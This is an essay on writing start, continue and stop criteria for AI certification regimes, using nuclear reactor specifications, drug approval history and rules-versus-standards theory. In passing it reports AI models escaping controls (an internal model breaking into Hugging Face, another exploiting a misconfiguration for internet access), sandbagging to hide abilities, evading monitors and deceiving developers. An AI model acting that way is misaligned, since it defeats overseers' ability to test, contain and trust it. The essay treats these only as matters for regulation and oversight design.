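# When AI development must stop, may start and may continue: writing decision criteria for certification regimes

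## What a certification regime decides

Under a certification regime for artificial intelligence, an organization applies stated requirements to decide whether an AI model or its developer may carry out an activity, such as training a new model, using it inside the company that built it, or releasing it to the public. Other industries have had such regimes for decades. In the United States, a manufacturer can't sell a new type of airliner until the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has verified that the design meets federal safety rules, and a drug company can't sell a new medicine until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal based mainly on the aircraft process, reports that researchers, policymakers and heads of AI companies have publicly supported something similar for frontier models. These are the general-purpose AI models at or near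 the highest level of capability of their time.

The visible part of a certification regime is its decision to approve or refuse, but most of the work is in setting the criteria for that decision. The criteria specify what a developer must show before starting, what must stay true afterwards, and what ends the activity. Without criteria, whoever makes the decision can veto an activity at their own discretion.

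### Certification and its neighbours

In industry, certification has a fairly narrow meaning. *Conformity assessment*, a guide from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), defines it as "the provision by an independent body of written assurance (a certificate)" that a product, process, service or system meets specific requirements. The independent body may be a government agency or a private firm. Such a certificate is only an assurance, and many companies buy one simply to impress customers. It becomes a permission when a law or contract requires it for some activity, as ISO notes is the case in some industries. In proposals for frontier AI, certification nearly always means this kind of permission.

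Licensing a company is different from approving a model, just as licensing a driver is different from approving a car's design, although people often confuse the two. A careful, honest, well-run developer can still produce a dangerous model, and certifying the developer's procedures would not reveal the danger. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) therefore recommends two certificates, one for the company's management system and one for the product. The terminology adds to the confusion, because "licensing" in American debates frequently means permission for one particular model.

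A test measures some property of a model, but a score on a hacking test, for example, doesn't determine whether anyone may release the model. Somebody has to attach a consequence to the score, and under voluntary testing nobody has, at least officially. In June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), which allows developers to give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. Its text rules out reading it as authority for any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that coverage has gaps if major developers decline to take part.

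In practice, voluntary and compulsory regimes have become harder to tell apart. Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*, relayed a CNBC report that the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, while the White House maintained that participation was voluntary. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, treats the result as a de facto licensing system. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that the White House had finalised its testing framework in August without publishing it, and the framework was still unpublished when Conner wrote in mid-October. Outsiders therefore can't check whether a given decision follows from any requirement, although allowing that check is most of the purpose of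 certification.

Finally, liability applies only after the harm has happened. In 1937 an American company began selling a liquid form of a common strep drug. Its laboratory had checked the flavour, appearance and fragrance, but nobody had tested for toxicity. The liquid contained diethylene glycol, a poison, and more than 100 people died before inspectors had retrieved what was left, as *Certified Safe* recounts. The next year Congress required evidence of safety before sale. The threat of a lawsuit makes companies more careful, and a liability system costs far less to run than an approval system. But liability depends on a victim who can prove the cause and a defendant who can pay, and neither is a safe assumption for the largest harms that people fear from AI.

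### Five points in the life of a model

A decision about a planned frontier model can be made at five points in the model's life. A point is a gate if a rule forbids the developer to go past it without a recorded decision.

Before training, there is no model to test, only a plan that sets out the computing power, data and security the developers intend to use and what they expect the model to be able to do. Such forecasts of a model's abilities are unreliable, but refusal costs least at this stage because the money has not yet been spent. Security also needs review this early. A trained model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, amount to a single computer file, and a thief who copies it gets the model without paying to train it, so it is too late to start protecting the weights at the public launch.

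During training, the developer can save and test copies of the unfinished model, so a reviewer can compare its progress with the forecast. Progress well ahead of the forecast is informative even when no single ability looks alarming. Pausing at this point loses little besides time, since training can resume from a saved copy.

*Use inside the company.* Employees and, increasingly, other AI systems begin working with the model. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) describes how this version can differ from the one customers eventually see. Companies often use "helpful-only" models internally, which comply with any request. The model may also be able to read the company's private code, write experimental code and launch training runs. The paper adds that internal use may have no clear start date. Researchers try the model on a few tasks, then a few more, and eventually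 the company depends on it.

*Release.* Outsiders get access, perhaps selected partners first, then everybody. By now the developer will usually have added safeguards, such as training the model to refuse harmful requests and filtering its inputs and outputs. The evidence is the most complete it will be before the public is exposed, but commercial pressure is also at its highest, since there may be a launch date.

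After release, millions of people use the model in ways that no tester thought of, and the developer keeps changing it and connecting it to new tools. At this stage the regime decides whether to restrict or withdraw the model, and the effect of that decision depends on how the model was released. A company can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, but if it has published the weights, other people have copies that no order can recall.

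### Why the law has mostly dealt with release

Kwon and Casper trace the focus on release to assumptions that lawmakers took from the regulation of ordinary products. These assumptions are that development comes before deployment and that the risk comes from use by outsiders, so duties begin when the product enters the market. This is sensible for a toaster, because a badly wired one endangers only a few engineers before it is sold. Release is also easy to see. Once a product is on the market, users complain, researchers test it, journalists write about it and competitors examine it, all without the developer's cooperation. A model used only internally generates none of these signals.

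Some older regimes begin oversight earlier, well before the public is exposed, when people understand the risks least. Nuclear plants have government inspectors on site, and drug companies submit their trial protocols to the FDA before and during testing.

The stronger reason to look inside AI companies is that their unreleased models help to build the next ones. Kwon and Casper quote Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, describing the company's Claude model as "playing this very active role in designing the next Claude". Amodei also put the share of AI-generated code inside the company at about 90%. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, set a goal of an automated research intern by September 2026 and "a true automated AI researcher by March of 2028". If AI systems came to design and build more capable successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement, a company could develop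 several generations of models before releasing any of them. A regime that acts only at release would then cover the last generation but not the earlier ones that helped to build it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) also starts from the expectation that the most advanced systems will be used first inside the companies developing them.

An internal model can also do harm directly. In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An "internal-only research model had the broadest confirmed role in the incident", according to OpenAI's technical report, quoted in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026). A rule about release would not have covered that model. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung et al., 2023) had already argued that licences for deployment alone may be inadequate, partly because a model can be stolen or leaked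 before its developer releases it.

A regime could also require permission for internal use, but it would be difficult to decide what counts. California's and New York's AI laws both refer to a developer using a model "extensively internally", and Kwon and Casper found no definition of "extensively" in either. If the threshold is low, researchers need a permit for routine experiments, including experiments meant to make models safer. A model can gradually come to run half the research department without anyone having decided that it should if the threshold is high or left to the company. Requiring permission at a recordable event, such as the first time the model is allowed to launch training runs, would probably work better than using a word like "extensively", though it would miss companies that give their models wide access in small steps.

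By autumn 2026, Toh (2026) had argued in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI* that safeguards must cover risky uses out of public view as well as public releases. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation had proposed that companies disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*).

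### Start, continue, stop, and what silence means

At each of the five points, the decision is whether to start, continue or stop an activity. A start criterion is what someone must show before the activity may begin. A continue criterion is what must stay true for the permission to remain valid. A stop criterion is a condition that obliges or entitles someone to suspend or end the activity. Restarting after a stop counts as a second start, but someone must also explain what went wrong the first time. The certification industry uses similar concepts. ISO (2020) added "decision", "expiry" and "restoration" to its standard vocabulary.

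A certification regime may fail to reach a decision because the regulator is short of staff, the test results are ambiguous, or the committee can't agree. The default in the rules then determines whether the activity is forbidden until somebody allows it or allowed until somebody forbids it.

Drug regulation in the United States has used both defaults for starting. Under the 1938 law, a company could sell a new drug unless the FDA rejected it as unsafe within 60 days. Today the company must wait for explicit approval, however long the FDA takes. The voluntary American review of AI models resembles the 1938 rule, because after at most 30 days the developer may go ahead with its partners, whether or not officials have reached a view.

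Whether development may continue by default depends on whether the permission has an end date. A one-year certificate lapses if nobody acts, so the developer has to submit new evidence to continue. A certificate without an end date stays valid, even as the model and its surroundings change, until somebody finds grounds to withdraw it.

Stopping usually has the opposite default, because an activity already under way continues unless someone notices a problem and acts. The federal government did so in June 2026, when it required Anthropic to suspend access to advanced models. Rules can reverse this default by suspending permission automatically when a specified event occurs, so that the developer must make the case for resuming.

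If a suspension lasts until someone lifts it, the developer has to show that it has fixed the fault before restarting. A fixed two-week suspension is less strict than it may sound, because the activity resumes on the fifteenth day even if no one has shown that the fault is fixed.

The default determines who has the burden of proof, which matters most when the evidence is inconclusive. Suppose reviewers examine ten models and find three clearly safe, one clearly dangerous and six unclear. If models are forbidden until allowed, three go ahead. If they are allowed until forbidden, nine do. Suppose also that five of the six unclear models are in fact safe enough and one is not. The strict default then stops five safe models but lets no dangerous ones through, while the permissive default stops no safe models but lets one dangerous model through. Which is worse depends on how much harm the delay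 would cause and how much that one model could do.

There is a good practical argument for putting the burden on the developer, who has the evidence. Kwon and Casper describe the circular problem regulators face otherwise. Regulators need to know a model's computing power, abilities and uses to establish that it falls under their authority, but they can't compel anyone to tell them until they have established that authority. Requiring developers to apply for permission avoids this problem.

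One objection to a strict default is that a developer may be unable to convince anyone that a model is safe, even if it is. *Certified Safe* favours approval but lists writing adequate requirements and designing reliable experiments among the major unsolved challenges. A strict default also lets a regulator block a product by doing nothing, without giving reasons that anyone could contest. *Frontier AI Regulation* would reserve licensing for the highest-risk activities, where other approaches look inadequate. That seems right, and it suggests that a regime need not apply one default to everything. It could forbid the release of the most capable models until it has approved them, and leave small training runs alone unless someone finds a reason to intervene.

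### The position in December 2026

Neither the United States nor the European Union has a statute that requires developers to get a permit before training, using or releasing a general-purpose model. Existing law mostly requires them to assess risks, disclose safety practices and report incidents, and some of these duties cover internal use. It also provides some powers to intervene against a model already in use. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes California's version as a way of producing evidence for later policy, and notes that New York and Illinois have followed with similar frameworks. The federal review before release is formally voluntary, as is the accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight that six companies signed with President Trump in September (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). *The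 strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares bills in Congress that variously propose compulsory approval before release, government testing before internal use, emergency halting orders specific to AI, and limits on how fast capabilities may grow. None of these proposals has become law.

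## How a decision trigger is written

A decision trigger is a written rule that ties an observable condition to a required decision. Many AI companies already publish similar rules, called if-then commitments, in their safety policies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a typical example. If a model can meaningfully help novices to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, the developer will strengthen its security, restrict deployment and monitor use in real time. This commitment leaves open what counts as meaningful help, who judges it, and how soon the new measures must be in place, so two careful people could look at the same model and disagree about whether the developer has to act yet.

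A complete trigger has eight parts. The first four are an indicator, which is the quantity or event to watch; a method of measuring it; a threshold, which is the value at which the decision changes; and an evidence standard, which is how sure someone must be that the indicator has crossed the threshold. The other four are a decision-maker, a required action, a deadline, and a condition that ends the action.

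### What goes wrong when a part is missing

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) quotes Google DeepMind's policy on cyberattacks, which applies when a model gives enough help with attacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". Expected harm matters, but nobody can observe it directly, so the policy states a goal where it should give an indicator. OpenAI's policy is instead based on what the model can do, such as automating a whole attack "against reasonably hardened targets", which is easier to test. Because the criteria differ, the same model could cross OpenAI's threshold without crossing Google DeepMind's.

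The measurement method matters as much as the indicator. In one test that Anterola and colleagues discuss, some models did up to 59% better when testers let them use 100 million tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) instead of 10 million, and the improvement showed no sign of levelling off. If a trigger doesn't specify the token budget, a developer who wants a low score can get one by ending the test early.

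Thresholds are often written in vague terms. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) examines a company's promise that even "a determined actor" should not be able to "reliably elicit" weapons advice from its model, and asks for more detail on both phrases. It is unclear, for example, whether one success in a hundred tries counts as reliable, or whether a student working for a weekend counts as a determined actor. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy listed cyberattacks as a danger but set no threshold, stating that the threshold and the safeguards were "not clear at present". Version 3.0, in February 2026, dropped the category. Anterola and colleagues note that the company continued to test for the ability without committing to what it would do after a bad result.

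The evidence standard in a decision trigger has to be explicit. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several developers announced in 2025 that new models had set off early warnings, or that they could not rule out that further testing would put the models over a threshold. Whether a developer that cannot rule this out must stop or may continue depends on who has the burden of proof, so the drafter has to decide who has it in advance.

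*What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) sensibly recommends settling thresholds while designing a test, so that nobody debates them once the results are in. It also recommends that experts reach consensus on whether a result exceeds the threshold, which suits research better than regulation. If a stop depends on consensus, any one expert can prevent it. A named person with a named deputy may be less wise than a committee, but is easier to reach when a decision is needed.

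Policies most often leave the last three parts to judgment. Anterola and colleagues cite a count by the evaluation group METR in which 4 of 12 published company policies contained no condition for halting development. Someone must also be able to carry out the action. The *AI Kill Switch Act*, introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026, would require certain entities to keep the technical means to shut down their systems. A duty to act "promptly" lets a company under commercial pressure take as long as it can justify. If no written condition for ending a stop exists, the stop either continues after the reason for it has gone or ends when the pressure to resume becomes strong enough, whether or not anyone has fixed the problem.

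### How reactors do it

The rules for American nuclear reactors provide an example of a complete set of triggers. Every operating licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has an appendix called the technical specifications, which *Nuclear Energy Activist Toolkit #5* (Lochbaum, 2013) explains in plain language. Their limits come from the plant's safety analysis, a study of what could go wrong and what the plant could withstand. In an example from NRC training material, the analysis assumes a maximum pressure of 1,325 pounds per square inch (psi), so the specification sets the limit at 1,325 psi.

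The governing regulation, the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 50.36 Technical specifications*, begins with safety limits, which bound quantities such as pressure to protect the physical barriers that keep radioactive material in. If a reactor exceeds one, the operator must shut it down, notify the NRC, investigate the cause and wait for the NRC's permission to restart.

A plant should never reach its safety limit, so the regulation also requires automatic protection, set low enough to correct the problem before the reactor gets there. In the NRC's *Standard Technical Specifications*, a template for Westinghouse plants, the safety limit for pressure in the cooling system is 2,735 psi, and the reactor shuts itself down at 2,385 psi. Both are sample values that a plant can replace with its own. The 350 psi gap allows for instrument error and for pressure that keeps rising briefly after the shutdown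 begins. AI policies that put their only threshold at the level of catastrophic ability have no such gap, because the model already has the ability by the time a test detects it.

Most of the specifications cover more routine matters than safety limits. A limiting condition for operation is the lowest level of equipment performance at which the plant may run. If performance falls below it, the plant has lost some of its safety margin, though an accident isn't necessarily near. The operator then has a fixed time to restore the margin or shut down.

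The specification for leaks from the cooling system is a good example. It applies whenever the reactor is running, starting up or still hot after a shutdown. It allows no leakage at all through the wall of a pipe or vessel, "1 gpm unidentified LEAKAGE" (a gallon per minute from an unknown source), 10 gallons per minute from known sources, and 150 gallons per day through any one steam generator. Every 72 hours the operator must check by comparing the water in the system with the water that should be there. The required actions, in outline, are these:

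| Condition | Required action | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Leak through the wall of a pipe or vessel | Isolate the damaged part | 4 hours |
| Other leakage above 1 gallon per minute (unknown source) or 10 (known source) | Bring it within the limit | 4 hours |
| Operator misses either deadline, or leakage through a steam generator exceeds its limit | Stop the reactor, then cool it part of the way | 6 hours to stop, 12 hours to cool |

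Suppose operators find an unexplained leak of 1.5 gallons per minute at noon. They have until 4 p.m. to reduce it. If they fail, the reactor must be off by 10 p.m. and partly cooled by 4 a.m. They don't have to persuade anybody that the leak is dangerous or get permission from the NRC to act. Once the leakage is back within the limit, the required action ends.

The limit for unexplained leaks is a tenth of the limit for leaks with a known source. AI decision triggers should likewise be stricter for worrying test results that nobody understands than for those with an established cause, such as a fault in the test.

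Much of the template's value lies in its rules for cases the ordinary trigger can't handle. If no listed action fits the situation, the operator must begin shutting down within an hour and have the reactor off within seven. A check not done on time generally counts as failed, though the operator gets a short grace period to do it late if there is reason to expect a pass. Under the separate specification for leak detectors, if the monitor in the building's drainage pit breaks, the operator must do the water comparison every 24 hours instead of every 72, and has 30 days to repair the monitor. An AI developer whose test equipment fails could carry on without a result unless the trigger forbids it.

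The template describes a loophole in its own rules. An operator with two faulty systems could keep repairing one as the other fails, restarting the clock each time, and run indefinitely without ever meeting the full requirement. To prevent this, the NRC requires the plant to cap the total time it runs this way.

The wording also took years to settle. The specifications require equipment to be "operable", and in 1980 the NRC had to write to reactor owners to clarify what the word meant. The Technical Specifications Task Force's *Writer's Guide for Plant-Specific Improved Technical Specifications* (2010) now serves as a drafting manual. It recommends units that match operators' instruments and ranges that require no calculation. It also says checks should begin with a verb such as "Verify", never "Ensure" or "Demonstrate". Verifying that a pressure is below a number has a clear end point, which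 ensuring safety lacks.

The NRC has kept the same basic scheme in the Code of Federal Regulations for newer reactor designs. AI regulators can copy the form of these triggers more easily than the numbers. Engineers can calculate what pressure a vessel will bear, but no comparable theory connects a test score with the harm a model will do. When Anterola and colleagues tried to derive a numerical threshold for biological weapons from expected harm, they found the evidence too thin. They did calculate one for cyberattacks, but used their own estimates for most of the inputs. An AI threshold therefore depends much more on judgement than a reactor limit does, even when it looks equally exact.

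### Rules and standards

Legal theorists distinguish between rules, whose content is fixed in advance, and standards, whose content is decided afterwards. A speed limit of 55 miles an hour is a rule, and a ban on driving too fast for the conditions is a standard. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) compares the two largely by cost. A rule costs more to write because someone has to work out the right answer beforehand, while a standard leaves everyone who has to obey or enforce it to work out the answer themselves. Rules are therefore better when the same question comes up often, and standards are better when it is rare or different every time.

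Companies consult the criteria whenever they plan a training run or decide how much testing to pay for, which is far more often than any regulator enforces them. This is a reason to prefer precise rules, even though so few companies train frontier AI models that a simple count would favour standards. Kaplow argues that people are more likely to follow the law when they can easily find out what it requires. A company that knows a certain score will shut down its product can prepare for that score months ahead. If the law forbids only "serious and immediate danger", the company has to guess how an official will interpret the phrase.

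Standards also tend to become more like rules as decisions accumulate and people learn what officials will accept. This works for careless driving because courts see thousands of cases. With only a few frontier models a year, each different from the last, precedents would accumulate slowly and soon be out of date.

Still, numbers also go out of date, and a legislature that writes a test score into a statute can expect the score to be obsolete before the statute takes effect. In tests, no model had completed a full 32-step attack on a simulated company network before 2026, and two models released that February failed in all ten attempts. Of two models released in April, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded in 2 of 10 attempts, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 at first and 6 of 10 in a later evaluation. Cybench, another well-known hacking test, was no longer a useful indicator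 because models were already scoring about 93%.

Precise triggers also encourage gaming. A company can choose favourable test settings, train its model to do badly on the specified test, or stop just short of the threshold. Some of this is harmless, and stopping short may be what the regulator wanted. It becomes a problem when a model stays below the threshold but is as dangerous as the models the threshold was meant to catch.

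Kaplow distinguishes whether a law is a rule or a standard from whether it is simple or complex. The complaint that a numerical threshold is too crude is often a reason to write a more complex rule, with several indicators and exceptions. It doesn't by itself show that the decision should be left to someone's discretion.

A standard's weakness shows most when someone has to apply it. An official might learn on a Friday evening that a model millions of people use for ordinary work may be helping criminals to break into hospitals. The company has most of the evidence and says the reports are exaggerated. The law allows the official to act on "serious and immediate danger", but each of those words is open to argument. Wrongly ordering a stop would cause a large and obvious loss, whereas the official could always justify waiting by pointing to the uncertainty. The standard would therefore allow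 the official to wait until Monday even if the danger were real. A rule based on numerical thresholds, however, would give the official no power to act on a danger that nobody foresaw.

Most workable criteria combine a numerical limit with judgement. In the reactor template, the measured behaviour of the core must stay within 1% of the predicted value. A larger discrepancy doesn't require an immediate shutdown, since the prediction may be wrong. The operator has seven days to re-examine the design and the safety analysis, decide whether the core is acceptable for continued operation, and set any necessary restrictions. If the operator hasn't done so in time, the reactor must be shut down within six hours. The deadline keeps the operator from using the review to avoid a decision. A regime could apply the same procedure when an AI model learns much faster than its developer forecast.

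A less satisfactory mixture puts numbers inside a judgement. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026) describes a draft under which the government could block a model's release if it judged the model to "imminently risk" more than 50 deaths or injuries, or damage above $1 billion. The figures rule out action over trivial harms, but they make the test look more precise than it is. They apply to harm that hasn't happened yet, so in practice the decision would depend on the forecast and on the meaning of "imminently".

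The number can also serve as a minimum. Officials must act when the indicator crosses the threshold and may act earlier if they have other grounds. Anterola and colleagues propose common thresholds of this sort, which companies could make stricter but not looser. This is probably the best arrangement for stopping a frontier model, because the number protects the decision from pressure in the cases people foresaw and officials can use their discretion in the others.

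### From "stop if it becomes dangerous" to a full clause

"Stop if the model becomes dangerous" contains an action but little else. Here is one way to turn it into a trigger for one danger, help with cyberattacks, in a model that the public uses through the developer's own servers. The numbers are illustrative.

> An independent laboratory shall test the public version of the model, with its safeguards running, every 90 days and within 7 days of any change to the model or its tools. Laboratory staff shall first spend 40 hours looking for ways around the safeguards. They shall then have the model make 20 attempts to take over a reference network without human help, using up to 100 million tokens per attempt. If 4 or more attempts succeed, the developer shall close public access within 24 hours of the laboratory's report. If 1 to 3 succeed, the duty officer of the certification body shall decide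 within 7 days whether access may continue, and may allow it only if the developer has found the weakness and shown that it is fixed. If the officer does not decide in time, the developer shall close access. A test more than 7 days late counts as 4 successes. Public access may resume when the laboratory has repeated the test with no successes and the certification body has confirmed the result in writing.

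The indicator is the number of successful attacks by the publicly available version of the model. Testing the model's raw ability, without safeguards, would be simpler but wouldn't separate well-protected models from the rest. Two models released in April 2026 already had that ability, so such a trigger would close every leading model. Anterola and colleagues similarly point out that the same model may be unacceptable when open to the public but acceptable when limited to a few trusted users.

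Their own proposal, which would trigger stronger safeguards rather than a shutdown, uses much of the same design: a fixed token budget, fixed test software, and a number of attempts that the testers announce in advance. But its evidence standard is meant to stop one lucky run from firing the trigger, and it doesn't. The trigger fires if the lower end of a statistical range for the true success rate is above zero, and a single success is always enough to put it there. With 1 success in 10 attempts, for example, the usual 95% range starts at about 0.3%.

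A range of this kind only helps if the threshold is higher than zero. With 4 successes in 20, it starts at just under 6%, so the laboratory can be fairly confident that the true rate is above 5%. The clause gives the count and leaves out the statistics, in keeping with the reactor industry's advice to use units that people can read off directly. (The calculation assumes independent attempts. They won't be quite independent if the laboratory uses the same trick to get past the safeguards each time.)

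In exchange for that confidence, the automatic trigger misses many cases. A model that succeeds in one attempt out of ten would reach 4 successes in 20 only about 13% of the time. It would succeed at least once about 88% of the time, which is why a single success already requires a review. The two levels also place the burden of proof where it is easiest to meet. At 4 successes, access closes without further proof. At 1 to 3, the developer, who knows the safeguards best, has a week to explain.

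The deadlines involve a choice between two kinds of harm. Closing access within 24 hours would disrupt customers who have done nothing wrong, including some who may be using the model to defend their own networks. A fuller version of the clause might exempt hospitals and security firms that the certification body had checked beforehand. The exemption would have to define who qualifies, or it would become a loophole.

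Even a trigger this detailed covers only one route to harm. Anterola and colleagues note that finding software flaws and carrying out a complete attack are different abilities, which improve at different speeds. Automated systems have already found hundreds of previously unknown flaws in open-source programs. A model could be excellent at finding flaws and still pass the test because it failed all 20 attempts on the reference network. Finding flaws therefore needs its own trigger and test. For dangers that no test covers yet, the duty officer would need a general power to close access on evidence of serious and immediate danger, although people could dispute what counts as "serious" and "immediate".

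## What a trigger can measure

The cyberattack clause relies on a test score, which nobody has before training. At that stage, a regime can use only indicators that the developer already knows, such as the size of the planned training run. Other indicators become available only later, so a regime needs several.

### Training compute and money

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, that a developer uses to train a model. The developer can estimate it from the training plan. For example, if 50,000 chips can each perform 10^15 operations a second and run at 40% of that speed for 60 days, they perform about 10^26 operations in total. An outsider can check the figure against the bills for chips and electricity, which is partly why lawmakers like this measure.

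The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that figure, or of learning that it will, and may argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. California's SB 53 sets the threshold at 10^26 and counts the compute used for later reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results. Its heaviest duties apply only to developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. New York's law uses the same two figures. In all three places, a developer whose model crosses the threshold must assess and report risks.

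Revenue is easy to check from a company's accounts and is a fair guide to whether the company can afford the paperwork, but it has little to do with danger. Under a revenue trigger, a new company with billions from investors and no revenue would escape the heavier duties, whatever models it trained.

Improvements in training methods create a different problem for the compute figures. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* combined capability scores with data on training compute and estimated that developers need about six times less compute each year to reach the same capability. At that rate, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today will take 10^25 in about 15 months.

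Capable models already fall below California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed on 4 December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year had used less than this, including some that advanced the frontier. The figure includes reinforcement learning, according to backslashN in the forum thread *backslashN's Shortform* (2026). Another commenter there pointed out that "most" allows for the largest models having used more. Since June, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 FLOP for large developers. The lower threshold would help, but Epoch AI estimates that a tenfold cut offsets only 15 months of improvement in methods.

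The total also depends on what the law counts. A developer can train a small model on the outputs of a large one, called distillation, so the small model's own training compute looks low. Keep the Future Human, an essay that proposes strict limits on computing power, would count the larger model's compute towards the total but exclude discarded trial models. A model can also do better by working longer on each problem, which takes more computing power at run time without adding to the training total. The essay's example of a limit therefore has two parts, 10^27 FLOP for training and 10^20 FLOP per second for running a model.

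Compute is still a good way to decide who has to apply and when to test. Anthropic's first safety policy, from 2023, required new tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute, meaning compute adjusted for better methods. It also required them every three months, in case other changes had made the model more capable. If a threshold of this kind is too low, the only harm is some unnecessary tests, which is a good reason to set it low.

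### Tests of dangerous capabilities

A test of what a model can do is a closer measure of the danger. The simplest tests consist of questions or tasks that a computer can mark, so developers can run them on saved copies of the model during training. They are better at showing which of two models is more capable than at showing by how much. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, an essay on measuring AI progress, points out that a small increase in score could reflect a large increase in ability, or the opposite. A threshold can still work, because it only has to separate models above some reference point from those below. But a rule that forbade improvements of more than ten points a year would be unreliable, because ten points might represent a different gain in ability each time.

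For biological weapons, a model's scores matter less than how much it helps a person who lacks the skills. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes a test in which novices attempt a simulation of the main steps of an attack, some with the model and some without. The difference between the two groups' success rates shows how much the model helped.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks like those involved in making a virus. Of the novices with AI models, 5.2% (about four people) completed the core sequence, compared with 6.6% (about five) of those who had only the internet. AI models did well on written biology tests at the time, so a trigger based on those tests may have overstated how much the models helped beginners in the laboratory. But with so few successes, the trial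 couldn't rule out a real effect, and developers had released better models by the time the results came out.

A certification body can't run a summer-long trial for every decision, but it could tie its triggers to the quick tests and occasionally run such a trial to find out what scores on those tests mean in practice.

Success on a test proves that the model has the ability, but failure may only mean that the testers asked in the wrong way. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* also mentions sandbagging, in which a model conceals a dangerous ability. Testers can partly guard against this by training the model further to bring the ability out, but they need much deeper access than an ordinary customer has.

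### Estimated risk

Estimated risk combines the probability of a harm with its size, so it accounts for how many people would misuse the model, what else they would need, and how much damage they would do. A capability score leaves these factors out. Aircraft regulators similarly expect a failure that would destroy an airliner to happen less than once in a billion flight hours, and engineers can support such a figure with records of how often individual parts fail.

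*Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) considers whether AI companies could do the same. A risk threshold might limit how many percentage points a model may add to the chance of criminals causing a certain amount of economic damage. In principle this is better than a capability threshold, because a capability matters only for the harm it could lead to. But nobody can yet estimate AI risk reliably, so the paper recommends that companies first decide how much risk is acceptable, use that to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds to make decisions.

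For example, using invented numbers, a regulator might accept one extra successful attack per century, and experts might guess that 200 people a year would attempt one with the model's help. The model may then raise each person's chance of success by at most 1 in 20,000. No trial with 150 novices could detect so small a change, so the regulator would have to pick a step that is hard to do without help, estimate how far the rest of the attempt depends on it, and set the capability threshold at that step. If 2,000 people a year would try, the threshold would allow ten times the risk the regulator accepted.

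So a capability threshold derived from risk still depends on guesses, but people can argue about those guesses before any particular launch depends on them. A company that had to produce a new risk estimate for each decision could change the 200 to 20 and get the answer it wanted.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored all twelve companies below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate. Several companies measure risk relative to their competitors, which allows the whole industry to become more dangerous without any company crossing a threshold. Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate people to decide how much risk is too much, and would give risk estimates a more direct role if they became more reliable.

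### Strength of safeguards

A dangerous ability may be tolerable if nobody can access it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* recommends pairing each indicator of risk with an indicator of control. When a model reaches a given level of danger, its safeguards must reach a matching level. If they can't, the developer pauses development or deployment until they do.

Developers can measure safeguards against misuse by the share of harmful requests that get through, or by how long skilled testers take to get around the safeguards. They can rate protection against theft by the kind of attacker it would keep out, from a lone criminal to a foreign intelligence service. They can test the monitors that watch AI agents by telling a model to evade them and counting how often it succeeds. Most of these measurements require a trained model, so they suit decisions about internal use and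 release, but a reviewer can check security against theft before training starts.

The results depend heavily on who is attacking. If ten testers fail for 40 hours, the safeguards can resist those ten people for that long. Millions of users have far more time between them, and the first to succeed can post the method online. A good safeguard score can therefore suddenly stop being valid, whereas a dangerous capability doesn't usually go away. A developer that knows which attacks the testers favour can also train its model to refuse those and little else. For a model with published weights, a good score means little from the start, since anyone with a copy can train the refusals out of it.

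### Incidents and near misses

Incidents come from real use, so they can reveal dangers that no tester thought of. Ziosi and co-authors note in *Trust but Verify* that models have already exploited previously unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases. They expect such incidents to become more frequent and more serious.

An incident trigger acts only after something has gone wrong. Near misses are more useful triggers than disasters because they happen more often and do less damage. *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation* (Lorica, 2026) describes how one of OpenAI's internal models exploited a network misconfiguration in September 2026 to get limited internet access, and how the company paused some training while it strengthened its safeguards. SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident mostly concerns actual harm, but it also covers some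 near misses, including a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

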